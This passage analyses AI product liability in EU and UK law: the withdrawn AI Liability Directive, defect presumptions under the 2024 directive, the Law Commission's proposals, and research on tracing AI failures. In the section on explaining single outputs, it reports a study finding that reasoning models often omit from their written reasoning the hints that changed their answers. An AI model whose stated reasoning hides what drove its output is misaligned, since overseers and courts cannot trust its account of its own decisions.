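Another objection was that the proposal would burden developers. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish MEP who drafted the Internal Market Committee's opinion, argued that the proposal lacked evidence and could harm innovation and competitiveness (Werner, 2025, *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*). Kai Zenner, who works for the German MEP Axel Voss, replied in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that a law that applies only after harm occurs does not require developers to change how they design or build anything. He accepted that companies would probably need insurance, but said that 85% of products and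 services on the EU's internal market were already insured.

Zenner's reply shows that the proposal created few new duties, but not that it would have cost nothing. If more claims succeed, somebody has to pay for them, usually through higher insurance premiums.

Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in Parliament, argued that it would help businesses too. Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that Voss told MEPs that companies face 27 different national liability laws. The Commission had estimated that more uniform rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. But the proposal left the meaning of fault, the standard of proof and the types of compensable damage to national law, and allowed member states to keep rules that favoured claimants more, so a developer selling in all 27 countries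 would still have needed advice on each country's law. Frattone concluded that the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses.

### Could courts reach the same result anyway?

Rimkute argues in *AI Liability After the AILD Withdrawal* that the controversy is overstated, because national courts may have to apply similar presumptions even without the directive. She argues that if a claim rests on a breach of the AI Act, the EU principle of effectiveness applies, which means national rules must not make it excessively difficult to enforce rights under EU law. She cites *Sanofi Pasteur*, the vaccine case in which the Court of Justice allowed judges to rely on circumstantial evidence.

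National courts can already draw some similar inferences. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from the event itself, such as a wheel coming off a moving vehicle. Courts can also infer that evidence a party withheld would have harmed its case, much as Article 3 would have required.

This could help a claimant, but it is less certain than a statutory presumption because *Sanofi Pasteur* does not require judges to draw the inference. Rimkute's argument also depends on a breach of the AI Act, and a court can hardly infer anything from the breach of a duty that does not yet apply. Lawmakers have delayed part of the Act since she wrote. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reported in spring 2026 that Parliament and member states both supported postponing the main high-risk duties to December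 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### How the proposal ended

MEPs put the proposal on hold while they negotiated the AI Act, and the Commission updated the text in July 2024 to match the final Act. Work then briefly resumed, according to Freeman, a litigator at the law firm Covington. In January 2025 Voss set out a timetable for adoption by February 2026, and a consultation opened on 3 February 2025. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

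Voss said in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* that the sudden change probably came from industry lobbyists who saw any liability rules as a threat to their business models. He rejected the argument that the AI Act made the directive unnecessary, because the Act tries to prevent harm and the directive would have applied after harm occurred. The German Socialist MEP Tiemo Wölken suspected American pressure, because the announcement followed a meeting in Paris between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and US Vice President JD Vance. Euronews (2025) reported that Wölken had sued the Commission to obtain its documents on the decision.

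Either kind of pressure may have affected the timing, but the proposal was already in trouble. Freeman notes that a group of member states and prominent members of Voss's own centre-right group strongly opposed it. Síkela later also blamed reluctance among national governments.

MEPs were divided too. A week after the announcement, the Internal Market Committee voted to keep working on liability rules, as Kroet (2025) reported. But in May it rejected the text by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Voss and Benifei had meanwhile asked the Commission to include an updated version in its next package of digital reforms.

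The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament had never adopted it, and it was still with the Legal Affairs Committee, which had planned to vote in January 2026. Parliament's 2020 resolution on AI liability was a request for legislation, made two years before the Commission's text. The Internal Market Committee adopted an opinion against the proposal in May 2025.

The European Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in the Court of Justice. On 3 December, its Legal Affairs Committee recommended against doing so, by 20 votes to 2 with one abstention (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that progressive members gave up the challenge to avoid weakening their case in another lawsuit, so the vote does not mean that all 20 members opposed AI liability rules.

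### Calls for a new law in 2026

Incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, revived the debate in 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the incidents had exposed gaps in protection when companies' experiments harm others. The withdrawn proposal might have helped in such cases, because a claim based on carelessness does not require the defendant to have sold anything. The victim would still have had to prove that the company ran its experiment carelessly.

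In October, Socialist and Green MEPs called for a new liability law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak wanted the law to cover testing and development, and compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

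Van Sparrentak's comparison fits strict liability better than the withdrawn directive, which would have left the person harmed to prove carelessness.

The Commission defended the withdrawal in the same debate. Its 2027 work programme, published two weeks later, includes no new law on AI liability. The programme's chapter on competitiveness includes plans for industrial AI and for investment in chips, data and computing power.

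## Presumptions of defect in new EU law and in the UK proposal

Under strict product liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the product was defective. For a complex product, that can be just as hard. New EU law contains several presumptions to make this easier, and the Law Commission has provisionally proposed one for the UK.

### Proving a defect under the 1987 Act

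Under the 1987 Act, the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The Act contains no presumption for any of these, but judges can draw inferences. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a mountain biker said his handlebar had snapped and made him fall, while the importer said the fall had snapped the handlebar. The trial judge believed the rider, and the Court of Appeal held that this was enough, although nobody had identified the exact flaw.

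A handlebar should not snap in normal use, so the failure itself is good evidence of a defect. Proving a defect is much harder when some failures are normal, as three cases about artificial hips show.

In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the steel stem of a patient's artificial hip broke about three years after his operation. The High Court held that the hip was not defective. Any artificial hip can eventually fail, so the break did not prove that this one was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The judge weighed the small risk of fracture against the design's benefits, and also considered the product's regulatory approval and its warnings to surgeons.

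In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), 312 people sued over a metal-on-metal artificial hip that shed tiny particles, which can damage the surrounding tissue. The judge held that shedding particles was not a defect in itself, because all artificial hips do it to some extent. The claimants had to prove that this hip was abnormally risky, for instance that its recipients needed early replacement surgery more often than people with comparable hips. They lost after a long trial dominated by expert evidence.

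*Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022) reached the UK Supreme Court from Scotland. Hastings had received a metal-on-metal hip in 2009. The product was later withdrawn from the market, regulators issued safety alerts, and some statistics suggested that it failed too often. Both sides agreed that the hip should have been at least as safe as the types surgeons would otherwise have used. But after experts re-examined the statistics, there was no longer reliable statistical evidence that it fell short of that standard. The Court held that the alerts and the withdrawal did not make up for this lack of evidence.

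The Law Commission notes on its project page that the little reported case law under the Act suggests significant difficulties in proving defect and causation in complex technical cases. AI claimants could be worse off than the hip patients, who could at least use a national registry of operations. If a court treated the shut-off like a broken hip, the household would have to show that the controller fails more often than comparable products, and probably only the developer has the failure figures.

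### Disclosure under the 2024 directive

The 2024 Product Liability Directive keeps the general rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Articles 9 and 10 make proof easier in specific situations.

Article 9 lets courts order the disclosure of evidence on much the same terms as the withdrawn proposal. The claim must be plausible, the order must be proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. A defendant that needs evidence to answer the claim can also ask for disclosure, so the household might have to hand over its settings and maintenance records.

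The court can also require a party to present its evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. This could matter a great deal for AI, because a household would learn almost nothing from several million lines of raw logs, even if the developer had disclosed everything.

Article 9 covers every product, whereas the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have allowed similar disclosure orders only for high-risk AI. But the withdrawn proposal would have let people request evidence before suing, while Article 9 helps only those who have already started a claim. Someone who cannot tell whether the model or the sensor was to blame may therefore have to sue to find out, unless national law allows earlier disclosure.

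### When courts must presume a defect

Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect in any of three situations. The simplest is when the defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires. An English judge may hold missing evidence against the party that withheld it, but does not have to.

The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the kind of damage that occurred. The recitals give an example relevant to AI, a product without the equipment the law requires for logging its operation. Without this presumption, a manufacturer could benefit from building a product that leaves no evidence. Breaking an unrelated rule does not trigger the presumption. If the heating controller exceeded a legal limit on radio interference, for instance, that would not show it was likely to let pipes freeze.

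The third situation is an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The claimant must show that the malfunction caused the damage, but does not have to explain why the product malfunctioned. The directive requires the court to presume a defect in this situation, whereas *Ide* only allows an English judge to reach a similar result.

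For AI, the word "obvious" is likely to cause disputes. A court would hardly need an expert to see that a robot lawnmower has malfunctioned if it drives into a pond. But often only an expert can tell that a credible medical reading is wrong, and even then, competent doctors make some of the same mistakes. The rule therefore works better for AI that controls physical equipment than for AI that gives advice.

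### Presumed causation and excessive difficulty

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". The New Law Journal (2022) described this rule, then still a proposal, as a potential shortcut to proving causation. According to the directive's recitals, courts should decide what is typical mainly from similar cases. This favours claimants in familiar accidents, such as a fire after an electrical fault, but there may be no similar cases for a new kind of AI failure.

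Article 10(4) covers claims that none of these rules resolves. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if two conditions apply despite any disclosure:

- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.
- The claimant shows that the product is likely to be defective, that the causal link is likely to exist, or both.

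The recitals list machine learning among the technologies that can make proof excessively difficult. They also mention causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but doesn't have to prove it or explain which features of the AI system cause the difficulty. The defendant can contest the claimant's argument.

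The presumption's value depends on the meaning of "likely", which the directive does not define. According to the recitals, national law often requires a high degree of probability, which would undermine people's right to compensation in such cases. As with the withdrawn proposal, a lower threshold could therefore help claimants much more in Germany, where the standard of proof is stricter, than in Ireland.

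Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* describes these rules as shifting the burden of proof "in certain cases". The burden shifts only if the claimant proves the facts that trigger a presumption, and the defendant can rebut every presumption.

### Where the directive applies

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after that date, so the old directive will still apply to millions of existing devices. If pipes burst in 2028 because of a controller sold in 2025, the claimant would normally have no presumption to rely on.

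The directive does not allow member states to make the presumptions stronger or weaker, so they should be much the same across the EU. But people cannot normally enforce a directive against a private company. If a country is late to implement it, its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but this may not be enough to create a presumption that the national statute lacks.

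According to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, Northern Ireland will also adopt the directive's rules by 9 December 2026, because some EU law on goods still applies there. A family in Belfast could therefore rely on a presumption of defect that is not available to a family in Liverpool with the same controller.

### The Law Commission's proposals

In a consultation paper published on 8 October 2026, the Law Commission provisionally proposes that "product" should include software and AI systems, whether a business supplies them inside a physical object or digitally. The definition would also cover the design components of social media and other online platforms. The wider definition may matter more for AI than the presumption, since strict liability currently seems to cover AI only when it is part of something tangible.

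Claimants could also sue more businesses, including online marketplaces and fulfilment companies, which store and dispatch goods for other sellers. Compensation would extend to lost or corrupted data and to property that people use for both private and professional purposes, and new rules would cover psychiatric harm. A chatbot user whose mental health suffered could benefit from these rules if the chatbot counted as a product and was defective.

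The Law Commission proposes "a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". The equivalent EU threshold is "excessive" difficulties. "Exceptional" suggests a stricter test, perhaps one that compares a claim with other product claims and excludes those that are merely expensive or technical. The presumption could apply to a large share of AI claims if opaque AI reasoning were enough to make a case exceptional. Otherwise, it might help only when evidence had been lost or destroyed.

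The Commission's list of key proposals mentions a presumption of defect but not of causation. A presumption of defect alone would help the household more than the patient whose tumour the software missed. Even if the software were presumed defective, the patient might still lose because the cancer could have spread anyway.

In one reported version of the risk-sharing mechanism, a defendant could accept the presumption and pay only part of the damages, unlike the usual all-or-nothing approach. When nobody can find out whether a product was defective, splitting the loss arguably reflects the uncertainty better than making one side bear it all.

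But if the defendant can choose whether to share the risk, its decision will depend on how good its evidence is. Suppose the reduced payment is a share s of the full damages, and the defendant has a probability p of rebutting the presumption at trial. Assume also that the claimant will win if the defendant fails. Leaving legal costs aside, the defendant pays less on average by accepting the presumption when:

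s < 1 − p

If the share were half, a developer would accept whenever it had less than a 50% chance of rebutting the presumption. With a 20% chance, it would pay £9,600 on average if it fought the household's £12,000 claim, but £6,000 if it accepted. With an 80% chance, it would pay £2,400 on average if it fought, so it would fight. The largest savings would therefore go to the developers with the weakest evidence that their products were safe, including any that knew of a defect.

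A court could limit this problem by refusing the reduction to a developer that had withheld records or failed to keep them. It could also set the share case by case, but that would lose some of the certainty that makes a fixed share attractive. The sums at stake can be much larger than for a flooded home because, as Legal 500 notes, damages under the 1987 Act have no upper limit. A seriously injured person who needs lifelong care could have to pay for half of it.

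### Early reactions

Before the proposals came out, Freshfields read the Law Commission's terms of reference as a sign that the question was how to reform the law, not whether to. The firm saw clear echoes of the EU directive and asked whether rebuttable presumptions might be next. It was also concerned about the burden on business if reform strongly favoured claimants. According to the terms of reference, the Law Commission had heard calls for reform from industry groups, insurers and specialist lawyers as well as consumers.

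The government has started to build on the review before it is finished. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that the budget of 28 October included a promise to consult next year on who should be liable when insecure technology leads to a breach. The pledge is one bullet point in a 166-page document and does not commit the government to any presumption.

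The consultation closes on 14 January, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to legislate. Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* points out that the review focuses mainly on England and Wales, so it is uncertain whether UK law will become more or less uniform.

### Difficulty of proof instead of a time limit

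Unlike the six-month rule, the newer presumptions have no fixed period. They depend on how the product failed, how the defendant behaved or how hard the case is to prove.

| Rule | What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| UK six-month rule | The goods fail to conform within six months of delivery | They did not conform at delivery |
| EU, disclosure | The defendant does not disclose evidence as required | Defect |
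| EU, safety rules | The product breaks a relevant mandatory safety rule | Defect |
| EU, malfunction | An obvious malfunction caused the damage | Defect |
| EU, typical damage | The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| EU, excessive difficulty | Proof is excessively difficult and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |
| UK proposal | The case involves exceptional evidential difficulties | Defect |

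The presumptions also differ in what the claimant must prove. The six-month rule helps only a buyer who has already proved a fault, whereas the newer rules let the court presume the defect itself, which is usually the hardest thing to prove about AI.

For AI, triggers like these have a clear advantage over a fixed period, because a frozen model with a rare flaw may not fail until its third year, and its reasoning will be no easier to explain then than in its first week. The disadvantage is that buyers will find it harder to tell whether the presumption applies. They can check six months against a receipt, but may need a lawyer, and eventually a judge, to find out whether proof is excessively difficult.

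Time can still matter as evidence. A stuck relay looks like an obvious malfunction in a new controller, but in a 15-year-old one it may just be wear. The manufacturer may also have a defence based on when the defect arose, although the directive makes this defence much narrower for software that the manufacturer can still update.

### What counts as a defect in AI?

A presumption of defect is useful only if the court knows what a defect is. If a kettle leaves the factory with a cracked joint, an expert can compare it with a sound kettle from the same production line. Copies of an AI model are identical, so there is no sound copy to compare with the one that failed. A claimant usually has to argue that the model's design is unsafe, as the claimants in *Gee* and *Hastings* did with artificial hips.

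Identical copies can also help claimants. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, the Court of Justice held that if devices in a series have an abnormal risk of failure, a court can treat each one as defective without proof of a flaw in that device. The recitals of the 2024 directive take a similar approach to products from the same production series. If one household proved that a version of the heating model was defective, other owners of that version could claim much more easily, but they would still have to show that the defect caused their damage.

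The level of safety people are entitled to expect is less clear. Suppose ordinary thermostats wrongly turn off the heating in one home in 5,000 each winter, and the AI controller does so in one in 20,000. The controller fails a quarter as often, but it may sometimes fail on a night when any ordinary thermostat would have worked. A judge who followed the reasoning in the hip cases might compare overall failure rates and find no defect. The household could reply that people are entitled to expect a heating controller never to turn off the heating in hard frost without a reason. *Hastings* does not settle the point, because the parties had agreed on which products to compare.

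Mindy Duffourc, a legal scholar at Maastricht University, argues that AI products do not fit the traditional test, which was made for products in a fixed condition, because they exhibit "behavior" (Legal Theory Blog, *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026). The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies but not for products. She also notes that US courts disagree about which digital technologies are products; the same gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another.

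The heating case illustrates the difference between condition and behaviour. A cracked joint in a kettle is there even when the kettle is off. But the model shut off the heating in response to its inputs that night, and an engineer who examined its weights might find nothing recognisably broken.

Duffourc proposes a new category, "risk management defects", for products that exhibit behaviour. For the controller, a court could ask whether the product kept foreseeable dangers under control, for example with a frost guard that turns on the heating below 5°C regardless of the model's output. An expert could answer that without explaining the model's reasoning. The risk is that a court would start asking whether the developer had managed the danger reasonably well, which is close to asking whether it was careless, and strict liability is supposed to spare claimants from having to prove carelessness.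 A court could avoid this problem by assessing only the safeguards in the finished product, not how hard the developer had tried.

The directive gives judges a longer list of circumstances to consider than the 1987 Act does. The list includes a product's ability to keep learning, the foreseeable effects of other products that connect to it, and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so. But the directive does not specify how much weight each circumstance has. The Law Commission has proposed a clearer framework for deciding what is defective. Its presumption will be hard to apply without one, because a defendant can't prove that a product was safe enough until it knows how safe the product had to be.

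### The burst pipes under both regimes

Suppose again that the pipes burst in Cork, this time after Ireland has put the 2024 directive into law, and that the controller was new to the market. The household and the neighbour could sue the controller's manufacturer, and the developer too if it supplied the model as a component. The frozen pipes and the log of the shut-off should make their claims plausible enough for a court to order disclosure. They could ask for the developer's cold-weather tests, the sensor readings from that night and reports of similar shut-offs in other homes. If the developer did not comply with the court's order, the court would presume a defect.

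If it did comply, the best argument for the household and the neighbour would be that turning off the heating on a freezing night is an obvious malfunction. The developer could again blame another company's sensor, which might persuade a court that any malfunction was not obvious. But blaming the sensor would not necessarily show that the controller was safe, since people may be entitled to expect it to cope with a foreseeable sensor error.

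The household and the neighbour could fall back on the excessive-difficulty rule. The log does not record why the model issued the command, which is the kind of problem the recitals describe. They would still have to show that a defect was likely. Reports of similar shut-offs in homes with a different brand of sensor would be strong evidence, because they would point to the model as the cause. If all the homes reporting shut-offs had the same sensor, the claim against the developer would be much weaker.

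Causation should be easier to prove. Burst pipes are typical of a heating failure in hard frost, so once a defect was established, the developer would have to prove that poor insulation would have caused the same damage anyway. The household could recover its £12,000, but not the price of the controller, and the neighbour could recover £3,000.

In England today, both could sue the manufacturer under the 1987 Act, but no presumption would help them. They could ask the judge to infer a defect, as in *Ide*. The manufacturer would cite the hip cases and argue that no controller is perfect. If the evidence was evenly balanced, they would lose.

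Under the Law Commission's proposal, the household and the neighbour would first have to persuade the court that their evidential difficulties were exceptional, and the missing explanation would support their case. The developer might answer that it had disclosed the model, the sensor readings and its test results, so an expert could investigate the shut-off in the ordinary way. If the court applied the presumption, the developer would have to prove that the controller was not defective. If the developer could instead accept the presumption and pay half, the household would receive £6,000 and the neighbour £1,500, provided they could also prove causation.

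The proposal would make the biggest difference if the household had bought the model as a phone app to run its existing boiler. Strict liability probably does not cover the app now, so the neighbour would have to prove carelessness. Under the proposal, the app would be a product, and the neighbour could claim for a defect in it even if the presumption did not apply.

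## Whether a developer could rebut the presumption

A defendant can in principle rebut any of these presumptions, but only with evidence. The six-month rule is based on the assumption that a professional seller can find that evidence more easily than a buyer. The heating developer has better access to its model than the household does, but if it still cannot explain the shut-off, it could lose because nobody knows what happened. Whether that is fair depends on what a developer can find out and what it has to prove.

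### Why AI failures are hard to trace

An ordinary thermostat follows rules that somebody wrote, such as turning on the heating below 18°C. If it goes wrong, an engineer can look for the faulty rule. If an AI model controlled the heating, an engineer could read every weight in it without finding a rule for when to turn the heating on. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) explains that in machine learning, an algorithm finds patterns in training data, and the resulting model applies them to new data.

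Some models' outputs are also partly random, so the same input can produce a different result the second time. If the developer reruns the model on the readings from the freezing night and it keeps the heating on, that does not prove that it worked properly that night.

The model is also only one part of the product. The controller may depend on one firm's sensor, another's weather forecasts and a third's servers, and each firm may keep its own records or none. AI agents make faults harder to trace because several can work together as a single system, so one agent's mistake may pass through the others and cause visible trouble only many steps later.

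Evidence also disappears when a developer replaces an old version without keeping a copy. A broken kettle stays with the buyer, but nobody can test the version that shut off the heating once the developer has overwritten it, just as nobody could test the burnt car in *Faber*.

### Experiments on finding the cause

Some of the clearest measurements of how well people and software can trace failures come from research on teams of AI agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures drawn from the logs of 127 such systems. The systems had failed to answer real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. For each failure, three experts recorded which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error.

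The researchers defined a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Let Z be 1 if the system failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let Z(t) be the result if somebody had corrected the mistake at step t and the later steps had followed correctly. The mistake at step t is decisive if:

Z = 1 and Z(t) = 0

If several mistakes met this test, the experts chose the earliest. The definition closely resembles the "but for" test in law, although a court would not automatically blame the earliest mistake.

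The experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and sometimes disagreed until they discussed the case. To check one web search, they might have to visit every page the agent had opened to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models could do this work. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

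Newer models do somewhat better. *ReCast* (2026) reports results for the step-by-step method with Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on Who&When and a newer benchmark called TraceElephant. Accuracy ranged from about 11% to 32%, depending on the model and the set of failures. None of these was among the strongest models at the time, so a better one might score higher.

Specialised methods have also improved on the early results. *StepFinder* (2026) describes a system that scores each step for signs of an anomaly. The system clearly outperformed methods that ask a language model to read the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that its method, which follows how an error spreads from step to step, had the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When in its own comparison. But every method in that comparison was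 much worse at finding the step than at finding the agent.

A court could not rely on a method that identifies the wrong step most of the time. The method's 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent is an average over many failures, so it does not mean that the method is more likely than not to be right about a particular failure.

The tests may be harder than a developer's task because the models could only read the logs, whereas a developer with a working copy can change one step and run the system again. They may also be easier, because Zhang and colleagues gave the models the right answer to the original question in half of the tests, and in a real dispute nobody may know what the system should have done. *BLADE* (2026) withholds the answer for this reason. Some failures may not have a single cause, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some cases in a larger successor to Who&When have several acceptable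 answers.

### Explaining a single output

Researchers can also look inside a model for the reason it produced a particular output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how internal features of one of its models combined to produce particular answers. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing.

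Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can store it, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If the heating model had written that it turned off the heating to save energy, the developer could not assume that this was the real reason.

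Other methods estimate which training documents influenced an output. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues applied one of them, influence functions, to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. This evidence would rarely help a developer rebut a presumption about timing, because if training data used before the sale caused the controller's shut-off, the fault was already there at delivery.

### Safe enough without an explanation

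A developer does not always have to explain the failure. A drug company can show that a medicine is acceptably safe without knowing exactly how it works, and a developer could try to do the same for an AI model. Whether this would be enough depends on what the court presumes.

If the court presumes a defect, the developer has to prove that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Good test results could prove this even if nobody knows why the model issued a particular command. If the court presumes causation, the developer has to show that the damage had another cause, and test results would not help much.

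The six-month rule presumes only that a proven fault was present at delivery. A fault in a frozen model must have been present then, so the presumption is correct and the retailer cannot rebut it. The presumption can be wrong if the fault was in a relay, a setting or an update, but these are the causes that ordinary engineering checks and version records are most likely to reveal.

### Evidence a developer could use

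The table sets out how far each kind of evidence could answer the three questions in a claim.

| Evidence | Did the product have a fault? | Was the fault there at supply? | Did it cause the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of readings and commands | Sometimes, for example if they show a correct response to the readings | Rarely, unless they go back to delivery | Often, because they show what the system did and when |
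| A replay on the stored version | Often, if the developer has all the original inputs | Yes, if the developer can also replay the version it delivered | Partly, because it can show whether a different input would have changed the command |
| Test records | Yes, if the tests resembled the conditions of the failure | Partly, if the developer tested the version it delivered | No |
| Proof of misuse or alteration | Sometimes, if the product was sound until somebody changed it | Yes, if the change introduced the fault | Yes, if the misuse alone explains the harm |

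A replay is potentially the strongest of these, but the developer can run one only if it has kept the model, the sensor readings, the household's settings and anything other services sent to the controller that night.

Randomness makes it necessary to repeat the replay many times. Suppose the same inputs lead to a wrong shut-off once in 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing at least one in n runs is:

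1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If a fault occurs about once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, so finding no fault would be weak evidence that none exists. With 30,000 runs, the chance is about 95%. An engineer could not break 30,000 kettles to settle one claim, but a computer might run a small heating model 30,000 times in an afternoon.

The same arithmetic applies to test records. If ordinary thermostats wrongly turn off the heating in one home in 5,000 each winter, a developer would have to simulate about 15,000 home-winters without a wrong shut-off to be 95% confident that its controller was no worse. The simulations would also have to include conditions that could cause a wrong shut-off, such as a sensor sticking in hard frost.

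### What the EU requires developers to log

The EU's AI Act will require some developers to create part of this evidence. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale. The Act does not require the logs to include a reason for each output, so a controller that recorded every command but no explanations could still comply.

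Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. A UK buyer can have six years to sue, so a developer that deleted its logs after six months could lose its best defence years before it heard of the case. Technical documentation, which includes signed test reports, must be kept for ten years after the system goes on the market.

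These duties were postponed in 2026 and now start in December 2027 for most high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The heating controller could fall under the 2028 date, but only if it counted as high-risk.

The UK has no general duty to keep logs of AI systems. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill, partly because opaque systems make it hard for people to get redress.

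### Replaying the freezing night

Suppose the heating developer has kept the version it delivered in September, the one it released in November, the January security update and all the readings from the night of 20 January. It runs those readings through each version thousands of times.

If every version turns off the heating despite correct readings, the replay would prove the household's case by showing that the fault was there from the start.

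If the September version keeps the heating on and the November version turns it off, the developer has shown that the update introduced the fault. That could rebut a presumption that the fault existed at delivery, but it would not be a defence under the 2024 Product Liability Directive.

The readings might instead show that the sensor reported 26°C in a freezing house. If the model keeps the heating on when an engineer substitutes the true temperature, the sensor's error explains the shut-off, although a safe controller should arguably have handled the false reading.

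The developer is worst off if no version ever repeats the shut-off. The cause could be an extremely rare output, a hardware fault or something nobody recorded. If the court had presumed a defect, the developer would need its test records to show that the controller was safe enough overall. If it had not tested the controller in hard frost, it would probably lose.

### Strict liability by another name?

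Developers could object that a presumption nobody can rebut is strict liability under another name. An irrebuttable presumption that a product was defective would go further than strict liability, because even under strict liability the claimant has to prove a defect. Developers would have to pay for harm caused by products that had no defect.

The objection is weaker against the six-month rule, because the buyer still has to prove that the product is faulty.

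The usual reply is that a presumption rewards developers who keep good records. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer faces 100 claims of £12,000 each, and its controller was sound in 40 of them. Suppose also that full records would show whether the controller was sound in every case, and that without records neither side could prove anything.

| | The developer keeps no records | The developer keeps full records |
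|---|---|---|
| No presumption of defect | Pays nothing | Pays £720,000 |
| Presumption of defect | Pays £1.2 million | Pays £720,000 |

Without the presumption, the developer saves £720,000 by keeping no records, whereas with it the developer saves £480,000 by keeping them. Courts can already hold missing evidence against a party, so the difference is smaller in practice, but the presumption still gives developers more reason to keep records.

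The reply depends on records showing whether the controller was at fault, and the tracing experiments give reason to doubt that they would. If full records could clear the controller in only 10 of the 40 cases where it was sound, the developer would pay £1.08 million, just £120,000 less than without records. That total would include compensation for 30 floods that its product did not cause.

Lawmakers could reduce this unfairness by letting developers rebut the presumption with proof of safety instead of an explanation. A developer that had tested its controller in severe cold, added a working frost guard and kept a copy of the version it delivered would then have a realistic defence. The tests would have to be demanding, or a developer could escape liability by passing many easy ones.

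### The presumption that computers work properly

English law already has a presumption about computers, but it favours the party that relies on them. A criminal court presumes that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says that, in principle, little evidence is needed to displace this presumption. The party relying on the computer must then prove that it was reliable, to the criminal standard in a criminal trial.

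Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require proof that a computer had been operating properly. Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage* reports that when the Law Commission consulted on changing this rule in 1995, the Post Office called it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and supported a presumption that computers were operating properly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999.

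In 1999, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, across its branches. Horizon reported shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who ran the branches, of theft, fraud and false accounting based on its data. In December 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that computer errors could have caused the shortfalls.

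The low threshold for a challenge did little to help subpostmasters who could not see Horizon's error records, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. The presumption meant that the Post Office did not have to prove at the outset that Horizon was working. It does not explain every conviction, since many subpostmasters pleaded guilty and no court examined Horizon in their cases.

To prove a defect, the household with the burst pipes needs evidence about a system that somebody else controls, as the subpostmasters did. Horizon is therefore a good reason to put the burden on the party with access to the system, even though that party may sometimes be unable to find the cause.

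### Attempts at reform

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on changing the presumption. The Law Gazette quoted the justice minister Sarah Sackman as saying that the overturned convictions showed the "fallibility of evidence produced by software".

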